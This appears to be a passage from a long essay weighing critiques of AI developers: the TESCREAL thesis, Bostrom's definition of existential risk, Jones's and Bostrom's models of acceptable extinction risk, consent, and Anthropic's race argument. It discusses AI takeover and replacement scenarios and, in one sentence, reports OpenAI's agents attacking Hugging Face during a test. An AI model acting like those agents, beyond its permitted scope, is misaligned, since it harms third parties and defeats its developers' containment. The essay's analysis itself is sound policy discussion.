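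The paper also cites more recent evidence. According to Globaia's condensed version, leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence on their mailing list in 1996. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that took points off anyone with an IQ of 100 and gave low value to work on poverty or climate change.

Huxley is weak evidence about anyone working today. He was also the first head of UNESCO and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, but his involvement does not make wildlife conservation a form of eugenics. The scoring system is more relevant, since people who rank one another by intelligence might rank machines above people once the machines are more intelligent. But they would have to believe that intelligence determines how much a being's life matters, and the scoring system is evidence only that some effective altruists valued intelligence for its usefulness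 in a job.

### One utopia, different odds

Torres argues that doomers hope for much the same future as accelerationists, who want AI built faster. In that future, people become digital and immortal and spread through space. The two camps differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first.

Some of the evidence that the fear and the hope share one set of values is good. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that enough should survive to rebuild the population, because then “there’s still a chance of reaching the stars someday”. The investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks doom very unlikely, also hopes AI will lead to interstellar travel, and he calls developing it a moral obligation. *TESCREAL*, a later reference article by Torres, describes the resulting plan: utopia is probably impossible without AGI, so humanity must build it as quickly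 as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. Somebody who held that view would have good reason to issue both the warnings and the promises.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan accepts much of this, agreeing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because they all believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

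Their disagreement about the odds also leads them to opposite positions on AI research. Yudkowsky wants to stop it indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. They share a hope for the distant future, but that doesn't make them jointly responsible for the AI race, which Yudkowsky is trying to end.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The best textual support for the thesis is the definition of existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. In *Existential Risks*, he wanted to understand the transition from a human to a “posthuman” society and how it could go terminally wrong. His definition, which the Alignment Forum reproduces in *Existential risk*, covers any outcome that would “annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential”.

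Bostrom (2013) wrote in *Existential Risks FAQ* that “the permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself constitute an existential catastrophe”, because humanity needs such technology to realise its potential fully. He added that “humanity” here did not mean “the biological species Homo sapiens”, and that it would not necessarily be a catastrophe if people replaced themselves with intelligent machines, though it might be if the machines' lives were far worse than ours.

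The table applies this definition to several futures, most of which involve AI that replaces human labour.

| Future | People | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and achieves nothing worthwhile afterwards | Dead | Yes |
| AI does all the work, and people live in comfort but permanently lose control of their future | Alive and powerless | Yes, if this ruins most of what humanity could have achieved |
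| AI does all the work, and people remain in control | Alive without jobs | No |
| AI impoverishes millions of workers for fifty years, and then society recovers | Many of them ruined | No |
| Humanity never develops advanced technology | Alive with jobs | Yes |
| Machines with excellent lives replace human beings | Gone | Not necessarily |

On this definition, a workforce that kept its jobs for ever by refusing all advanced technology would fall into the same category as an extinct species, while a planet without human beings might not. If humanity needs AI to reach its potential, people can fail humanity by never building advanced AI as well as by building it badly.

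That condition matters because Bostrom wrote about advanced technology in general, and he thought it sensible to stop or delay particular technologies, such as biological weapons. He also wrote about permanent failure, and a pause of six months, or even fifty years, would not count as one. A critic has to show that giving up AI alone, for good, would be a drastic loss by Bostrom's standards.

Bostrom's estimates give the critic some support. He estimated that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10⁵⁴ years of life if most minds run on computers. If we measure humanity's potential by years of life, a civilisation that settled the stars but never created digital minds would achieve only one part in 10²⁰ of the larger figure. Bostrom didn't commit to this measure, and he also made his argument counting only people living on Earth. But anyone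 who does measure potential this way has a strong reason to want machines that think.

Torres pointed out in IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk defined the term differently, as a threat to “the existence of our entire species”. Under that definition, our replacement by machines would be an existential catastrophe, however well the machines lived. Most people who hear a warning about existential risk will probably assume it means this. A speaker using Bostrom's definition could therefore promise them to prevent an existential catastrophe without promising that any of them would survive.

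### Leaving out the people now alive

The accusation that the speakers want to make people unnecessary can mean either that longtermists would save humanity while neglecting the workers who live through the change, or that they would accept a future with no human beings in it.

Torres argued for the milder version in a conversation with the writer Douglas Rushkoff. According to Mindplex, Torres said the bundle treats the suffering of living people as trivial compared with trillions of possible posthumans. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave critics a good example in a 2019 working paper. They suggested that when we compare actions, we can often begin by ignoring their effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, which is far longer than anyone now employed will keep working.

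The longtermist arithmetic can also count against people now alive. With Bostrom's low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives on average. (His FAQ mistakenly gives ten billion.) If a government had to choose between that reduction and saving 50 million displaced workers from starving, the reduction would count for more.

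But Bostrom proposed maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe only as a rule of thumb. He said it wasn't absolutely valid, because there are other moral ends, and that the right answer might be to help people now and reduce existential risk as well. Half a century of mass poverty is not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, but someone who accepts his definition can still find such poverty appalling.

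A fairer complaint is about attention and money. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that treating superintelligence as destiny makes it a more urgent question than democratic governance. Brennan replies that large effective altruist funders divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that protect future generations. How well they divide it is debatable, but they pay for malaria treatment, so they have not abandoned people alive today.

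### Those who welcome successors

Some people accept a future without human beings. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession* that AI will inevitably succeed us and that we should prepare for this and embrace it. He gave four reasons on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025: no government or organisation can make humanity act as one, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thought people could choose whether to see such machines as their offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

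The roboticist Hans Moravec had gone further in the 1990s. He called intelligent machines our "mind children" and thought we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute", though he hoped we could arrange a comfortable retirement first. Moravec made our reason for staying depend on our usefulness, which is very close to what critics accuse the whole industry of wanting.

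Yudkowsky could accept most of Sutton's forecast, but he wants to stop it from coming true. So they disagree much more about whether to welcome the outcome than about whether it will happen. Torres's account, in which the camps share their hopes and disagree about the odds, fits Yudkowsky and Andreessen but not Yudkowsky and Sutton.

Sutton and Moravec are not representative of longtermists, since neither based his case on the number of future lives or was a leader of effective altruism. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who wrote the *Cosmist Manifesto*, belongs more clearly to the TESCREAL bundle. Gebru told Torres that Goertzel wanted to build AGI to create posthumans that would not even be human. The manifesto, however, describes people merging with technology and an indefinite lifespan for “those who choose to leave biology behind”, which implies that others could choose to remain biological.

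Longtermists have put much of their effort into keeping AI under human control, which suggests that they don't want it to take over. But if they accept Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, they can't apply the term to the replacement of human beings merely because human beings would be gone. To object, they have to argue that the successors would lead worse lives or waste the future, or that replacing people is wrong for another reason, such as their not having agreed to it. A parent who doesn't want her children to be the last generation can object whatever the value of the successors.

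### Fear without longtermism

That parent can also fear AI without sharing any of the seven ideologies, because a 10 percent chance that it kills everyone now alive already means about 800 million deaths on average. Gebru recalls that more than ten years earlier, someone gave her the longtermist argument that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else. But Brennan points out that hardly anyone who gives up a career over AI risk thinks the chance is one in a billion.

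Governments have some of the same worries. AlgorithmWatch mentions the Alignment Project, an international research fund whose backers include the British and Canadian AI safety institutes. Its founders justify the fund by arguing that present methods of controlling AI will probably be insufficient for future systems. Officials can believe this without sharing the hope of colonising a galaxy.

Brennan draws too strong a conclusion from this. Brennan first writes that the disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts and has little to do with philosophy. Later in the essay, Brennan says they disagree “entirely and exclusively” about what utopia ought to look like, which is a question of values. Both disagreements exist. Facts about AI determine how likely it is to kill us, but they can't settle whether a universe full of contented machines would make up for our absence.

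### Ideology or money

Gebru and Torres also claim that these values drive the race to build AGI. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the ideologies just as important. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* stresses the commercial motive instead. It cites a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. A company could pursue that target without holding any of these ideologies.

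Ideology and money may explain different periods. Ideology helps to explain why a few people set out to build AGI when they had no product to sell and most researchers found the idea laughable. Once investors had seen from ChatGPT that people would pay for such systems, money was reason enough to continue. If so, persuading every longtermist in the industry to change their values now would probably do little to slow the industry down.

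Jaiswal sets out the historical link to eugenics without testing it against this commercial explanation. Torres writes in a reference article that a growing number of scholars are examining the ideologies behind the race, but Torres co-wrote the thesis whose reception the article describes. To show that the values caused the race, Gebru and Torres would need evidence that the developers would have chosen differently without those values. For example, a developer turning down a profitable but narrower product to pursue AGI would be stronger evidence than shared friends and reading lists.

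### Altman, Musk and Amodei

Particular people's aims are easier to judge from their own words. Musk has called longtermism “a close match for my philosophy” and speaks of a duty to “maintain the light of consciousness”, a phrase that could include conscious machines. But by his own account he fell out with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, partly because Page accused him of favouring his own species. He is therefore very unlikely to want machines to replace humanity.

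Altman signed up with a company that hopes to preserve customers' brains for uploading, and invested $180 million in another that is trying to prolong human life. Both are transhumanist projects, but wanting to live longer doesn't imply wanting anyone else to disappear. In *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, he wrote that people might serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or might merge with it. He thought merging was probably the best outcome. This is good evidence that he shares part of the vision Gebru and Torres describe, and it should trouble anyone who wants to remain an ordinary human. But he presented merging as a way for people to avoid disappearing, so the post isn't evidence that he wants them gone.

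Amodei fits the thesis least well. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he wrote mainly about curing diseases, reducing poverty and finding meaning in life once AI can do most work. Those are hopes for human beings, many of them already alive. He has not said that he wants machines to take humanity's place, so a critic who accuses him of wanting to make people unnecessary would have to rely on what Anthropic's products do to people's jobs.

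## Whether the benefits could justify the risk

Amodei hopes AI will cure diseases and reduce poverty, but also sees a 25 percent chance of things going very badly. He has a coherent reason to keep developing AI if the benefits are large enough, just as a heart patient may agree to an operation that could kill her. Whether they are large enough depends on the size of the risk, the kind of benefit and whose lives count.

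According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the economist Charles Jones had seen developers such as Altman acknowledge both the benefits and the dangers of AI. He tried to work out how much danger the benefits would justify. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) found that a society might reasonably accept a one-in-three risk of extinction or no risk at all, depending on assumptions that look like technicalities.

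### The price of faster growth

Jones imagines AI that helps or replaces human researchers, so that consumption per person grows by 10 percent a year. In the United States, it has grown by about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Each year of running the AI also carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Jones chose the 10 percent as a generous assumption about AI and made up the 1 percent for illustration. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive immediately, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(0.1T) and leaves a chance of survival of e^(−0.01T).

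To compare money with lives, he values a year of life at $250,000, a typical American figure and about six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. One more year of AI would raise that person's consumption by $4,000 a year. A 1 percent chance of losing a life worth $250,000 a year costs $2,500 a year, so the gamble is worthwhile. At a 2 percent risk, the cost would be $5,000, which is more than the gain, and society should switch the AI off at once.

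At 1 percent, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the next year's gain and loss are then equal. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. Jones uses a standard one:

- u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1
- u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), if γ is any other number

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, and γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Death has a utility of zero. Jones chooses the constant ū so that life is better than death, with a year of life today worth six years' consumption.

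If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich people already are. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as they do now, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction during that time. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

If γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. The average American today has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 7. Society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, when the accumulated risk is 2 percent.

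So two people with the same beliefs about AI could reasonably accept different risks, one 33 percent and the other 2 percent, if they disagree about how much great wealth improves a life. Jones finds the logarithmic version unappealing because it would justify almost any chance of extinction in return for unlimited consumption. He notes that many economists prefer values of γ above 1.

### Why longer lives change the answer

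In a second model, Jones assumes that society either switches on the AI, at a one-off risk of extinction, or never uses it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once. Jones also considers AI that halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the largest extinction risk that society should accept in each case.

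| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and 200-year lives | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and 200-year lives | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, infinite wealth would raise an average American's utility only from 6 to 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at its present level forever, this gain would justify a one-in-seven risk of extinction. The figure in the table is half that because people would gradually get richer even without AI.

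Longer lives are different because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. Jones describes lower mortality as “in the same units” as existential risk, since both are measured in years of life. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2 percent, his formula would still give an acceptable risk of about 26 percent with γ at 2. Nearly all of the 29 percent in the table therefore comes from the lower death rate rather than faster growth.

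This is a problem for anyone who fears extinction but mainly promises abundance. Unless utility is close to logarithmic, even infinite consumption wouldn't justify Musk's 10 to 20 percent risk, so he would also have to expect AI to lengthen lives. Amodei has written a good deal about curing disease, which is the kind of benefit that could justify a larger risk. His 25 percent estimate is just below Jones's limits for 200-year lives, and it includes some outcomes less bad than extinction. But nobody knows whether AI would double the human lifespan, and the cures would be a reason to build the dangerous AI only if a narrower, safer system couldn't find them.

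Jones admits that he left out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds. Houlden later found an error in his code, and his corrected results from August 2025 show that a pause would be best under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each individual faces the same danger. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his table allows.

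### The longtermist sum

Longtermists consider extinction worse than the deaths of everyone alive would be on their own, because it also prevents every later generation from existing. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the accessible universe, so each year of delay loses a huge number of worthwhile lives. Still, he concluded that utilitarians should try to maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles the universe, rather than how soon it does so.

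A delay would lose only some years of that future, while extinction would lose all of it. If a civilisation could last a billion years, adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction would shorten its future by ten million years on average. Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. At the same rate, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, from 10 percent to 9.999999 percent.

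A longtermist who sees a sizeable risk of extinction and still wants AI to replace human labour quickly is therefore inconsistent, unless waiting would not lower the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure so small a change, so in practice the longtermist has to ask whether delay would make extinction more or less likely. The years of prosperity lost to the delay hardly affect the decision.

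Waiting could make extinction more likely. Suppose ten years of research would cut the extinction risk from AI from 10 to 8 percent, but each year also carried a 0.3 percent chance of extinction by war or engineered disease, which a well-behaved superintelligence would have prevented. The delay would remove two percentage points of risk and add about three. Waiting might also let a less careful developer take the lead, which is the race argument. Even when such a calculation favours waiting, it supports only a delay, because giving up advanced technology for good can also count as a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition of existential risk.

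Barnett, of Mechanize, doubts that delaying AI would reduce the risk of extinction much. By this standard, even a small reduction would justify a delay, so his case for speed has to rest on a different one.

When Jones gave future people more weight, with γ at 2, the acceptable risk in return for infinite consumption fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, as a longtermist would expect. But when AI also doubled lifespans, the acceptable risk rose to 91 percent, because all future generations would enjoy the longer lives. This doesn't really conflict with Bostrom's sum, because Jones's society must either use AI now or keep lifespans at 100 years permanently. If it could wait until AI was safer, later generations could have the longer lives without taking that risk.

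### Counting only people now alive

Someone who counts only the interests of people already living has a much stronger reason to hurry. About 170,000 people die every day, and a cure for ageing that arrives after their deaths is no use to them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows from counting only people now alive, leaving aside the future generations on whom his 2003 argument depended. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

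In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, its medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy is then about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If the risk of failure is x, launching superintelligence lengthens the average remaining life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below about 97 percent.

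That figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

People can also wait for AI to become safer, so Bostrom next calculates how long they should wait. Suppose the risk is 20 percent and researchers reduce it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year raises the chance of survival from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of one-fortieth. But about one person in forty would die during that year, which nearly cancels the gain. Bostrom finds that the best wait is only about eight months.

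| Risk if launched now | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 6.8 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The longest waits are usually best when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because people gain little by waiting if it is slow and needn't wait long if it is very fast. But the best launch date depends heavily on the assumptions. When the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice in the table is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before it, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching at once is best again.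 Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

His more general conclusion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use its abilities to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is ten years away, the risk is 20 percent, and society is free to speed up the research. The best plan in that case is to build AGI as soon as possible and then wait 1.3 years.

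That conclusion depends on Bostrom's assumption of rapid early progress. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent a year for the next year. The pause also protects people only if developers can contain the system while they study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, which suggests that some of the danger comes before release.

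Bostrom wrote that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also warned that a badly run pause could drive development underground, move it into the military or turn into a permanent ban.

He has shown that someone can expect a high chance of catastrophe and still want AI soon without contradicting themselves. But speakers can't switch between his two calculations as it suits them. If they call extinction the world's most important problem because of the lives of future generations, they must also count those lives when deciding how fast to develop AI.

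### What the patient wants

The mathematician Olle Häggström called AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and accused Bostrom of arguing for it in *Full speed ahead*. Bostrom holds that older people have more reason to want AI early, but Häggström, who is 58, feared that the race to superintelligence would kill him before he reached 65.

Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind the gradual disempowerment argument, objected in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. He said they also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that although concern for children favours waiting, concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, and that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He agreed that the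 wish for the world not to end needed a separate analysis, which he had not done.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, we would probably not be here. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than as if they value all possible future people equally. Habryka accepted this, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

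Another reader tested how much this difference matters by rerunning Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. In the case where the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. Some cases in Bostrom's basic timing table had called for launching at once, but in the rerun every case called for waiting at least four years. So the argument for hurrying depends on people caring almost nothing about what happens after they die, and few parents would say that of themselves.

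### The people who have not agreed

A surgeon needs the patient's permission to operate, but nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they accept a risk of extinction. Some would refuse, and small children are too young to decide. Anyone who builds a dangerous AI imposes that risk on all of them, including those who have publicly asked the developers to stop.

The people deciding may also want to take more risk than everyone else would. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. But he found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, because they ignore the loss to later generations. A developer who expects profit or fame from success has a further reason to go ahead.

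Kulveit similarly objected that the surgery analogy let a social planner make the patient's decision. Bostrom replied that people can compare the likely results of different choices regardless of who should choose. This is a fair defence of his paper, but the companies can't use it, because working out that an operation would be good for someone doesn't entitle anyone to perform it.

A better reply is that nobody has consented to going without superintelligence either. If governments banned it, a dying woman whom it might have saved would be harmed by a decision she didn't make. No policy on AI could get everyone's agreement, and societies already allow some people to endanger others, for example by driving or running chemical plants.

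Failing to rescue someone is still morally different from exposing them to a new danger. If a patient refuses treatment and dies, the doctor who left her untreated has respected her wishes. Drivers and chemical companies follow laws made by politicians whom voters can remove. The reply shows that unanimous consent is too much to ask, but it supports a public decision about AI, made by people who answer to those at risk, and gives a company no right to decide by itself.

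### Who gets the benefits

Jones's models use average consumption, which can rise a great deal while most people gain nothing. If AI replaces human labour, the income that used to go to workers may go to the owners of the machines, but extinction would kill both groups.

An example using Jones's utility function, with γ set to 2, shows how much the distribution of income matters. Everyone begins with today's average consumption and a utility of 6. If AI gave everyone unlimited wealth, their utility would rise to 7, and an extinction risk of up to one in seven would be acceptable. If only a tenth of the population became that rich and everyone else's consumption stayed the same, average utility would be 6.1, and the acceptable risk would fall to 1.6 percent. If the other nine-tenths also lost a tenth of their consumption, average utility would return to 6, and no risk of extinction would be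 acceptable.

The same problem affects longer lives. A reader of Bostrom's paper asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours. Another reader described a worse outcome, in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models leave this out, because the worst outcome they include is death.

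Bostrom and Jones point out that poor people may have the most to gain. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and a 1 percent annual risk, somebody who consumes $20,000 a year should want to run the AI for about 11 years, while somebody who consumes $80,000 should refuse to run it because extra money would add little to an already comfortable life. Bostrom adds that people who are old or sick have little time to wait. He argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should launch superintelligence sooner than his other models suggest.

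In Jones's model, the executives of AI companies, who are extremely rich, have almost no reason to risk their lives for more consumption. Poor people have a good reason, but only if the gains reach them. Jones assumes they will, and Bostrom sets aside most questions about who would benefit.

Defenders can reply that new technology usually gets cheaper. The high price of a new medicine tends to fall once competitors can copy it, and AI that did the work of doctors and chemists could make treatment cheaper still. This is plausible, because medicines cost little to copy once somebody has discovered them. Governments could also tax AI's owners and share the money, but this reply is less convincing, because people whose work nobody needs would have lost much of their power to demand a share.

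## Whether "someone else would build it" answers the charge

A developer who doubts that AI's benefits justify the risk may still have a reason to build it if others will build it anyway and take less care. This is the race argument, the usual reply to the charge of recklessness. It can hold even if the risk is large and the public hasn't agreed to bear it. Anthropic has set out the argument in detail, so the fairest place to start is the company's own texts.

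### The calculated bet

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values the company wants its AI model to have. It also explains why Anthropic develops AI despite considering it potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history. "We don't think this is a contradiction; rather, it's a calculated bet," Anthropic wrote. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

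Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why safety researchers would need the most capable models. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them. Researchers also have to learn how a method's reliability changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will need convincing evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expects to get only by using such models.

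Such models cost a lot to train. In the constitution, Anthropic calls commercial success central to its mission because it pays for frontier research and gives the company more influence over policy and the rest of the industry. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that “most or all knowledge work may be automatable in the not-too-distant future”. A company that expects this and needs revenue has good reason to sell AI that does knowledge work. Revenue from the product that might replace workers then pays for the research that might prevent extinction, so the same plan explains both the warning and the sales.

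The plan reduces the risk only if four claims are true:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not the careful developer builds it.
2. A careful developer at the frontier lowers the risk.
3. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel that gain.
4. It has to sell AI that can replace human labour in order to stay at the frontier.

The bet can be finely balanced. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the careful developer stays out. If it joins, its care removes 4 percentage points, but its competition makes other developers hurry, which leaves less time for safety work and adds some risk back. Joining lowers the overall risk only if the added risk is less than 4 points.

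| Risk added by a faster race | Total risk if the careful developer joins | Compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 19% | 1 point lower |
| 4 points | 20% | No difference |
| 5 points | 21% | 1 point higher |

Nobody has measured either quantity, and a small error in one of them reverses the answer. If the founders overrate themselves and their care removes only 3 points, the gain in the top row also disappears.

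The 4 points could arise if a rival's AI carries a 20 percent risk, the careful developer's AI carries 10 percent, and the careful developer has a 40 percent chance of finishing first. The average risk is then 16 percent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20). But this assumes that the first powerful AI determines the outcome. If rivals finish their own systems a few months later, the world faces the risk from those systems too, unless the careful developer has used its lead to change how rivals behave or to defend people against what they build.

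### Is powerful AI coming regardless?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the transition to powerful AI “both turbulent and inevitable”, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He argued that stopping the technology or slowing it substantially was “fundamentally untenable”, because the recipe for building it was too simple and authoritarian countries would continue if democratic ones stopped.

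Critics reply that people who feared AI helped to make it inevitable, and they cite Amodei's career. At OpenAI he co-led the team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers still considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to grow the models gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as it could but delay releasing the result, to gain a lead over less careful developers and time to make the model safe.

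OpenAI offered customers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, sooner than Amodei had wanted. DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers to do the same. Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic had also published the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Competitors could use them to estimate how much they stood to gain by spending more.

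This is good evidence that people who feared AI brought it forward, perhaps by years, but weaker evidence that nobody else would have built it. Google had already invented the transformer, and its researchers wanted to train bigger models even when their managers refused. Hao also reports that most companies limited their spending until they saw from ChatGPT, in late 2022, that there was a market. Amodei had left OpenAI by then. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring but kept it for safety research, so it passed up one chance to start the rush.

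However the race began, AI development might now continue without Anthropic. People who fear AI have argued online about what would happen if the company stopped. One of them guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, it would delay AGI by five to ten years, because everyone else largely follows their lead. He cited o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Many researchers had considered the idea, but they invested heavily in it only after OpenAI showed that it worked. Another participant, who had quit research on making AI more capable about ten years earlier, couldn't tell whether quitting had slowed anything down.

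So the claim that someone else would build it is much more plausible if one company stops alone than if the leading companies stop together. Its plausibility also depends on what governments do. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. Those restrictions covered access to finished models, which is easier to control than training, but they show that a government can hold back the leading companies.

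In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) denied that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He argued that technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes what makes money. Amodei might answer that American regulation doesn't bind China. That is a reason to expect that somebody will eventually build powerful AI, but it doesn't show that they will do so as soon or as hastily as companies in an unregulated race would.

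### Does the care outweigh the speed?

In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to make AI safer could speed up the deployment of dangerous systems, and said it must make every effort to avoid this. It generally did not publish its research on making models more capable. It began releasing Claude to the public only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

That restraint did not last. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors it would spend a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. In October 2024 it became the first large developer to release an AI agent that could operate a computer by itself. By September 2026, as Karpf pointed out, Anthropic was winning the race. A company in the lead gives its rivals a much stronger reason to hurry than one that follows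 at a distance. The third claim on the list is therefore harder to defend now than when Anthropic kept Claude to itself.

Anthropic's best reply is that its influence has grown too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it would make AI companies compete on safety by building carefully and still succeeding commercially. There has been some imitation. When Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But the evaluators can reduce the risk only if the companies act on what they find.

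Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI developers, in 2025, Anthropic's policy chief Jack Clark complained that it could endanger smaller companies by imposing multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations. The bill's author called this misleading, because the law covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on the computing power for a final training run. Clark also objected to unclear definitions, as a lawyer might reasonably do. But a company that justifies building frontier AI by its influence on the law needs to have used that influence to get stricter rules.

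In January 2026, Amodei wrote that competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the danger of AI acting on its own, and that legislation was “the only solution”, in a passage Lockwood reproduced. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared politicians to Tolkien's Treebeard, a walking tree who takes a whole day to greet another tree. If politics is that slow, influence over it may come too late to offset Anthropic's acceleration of AI development.

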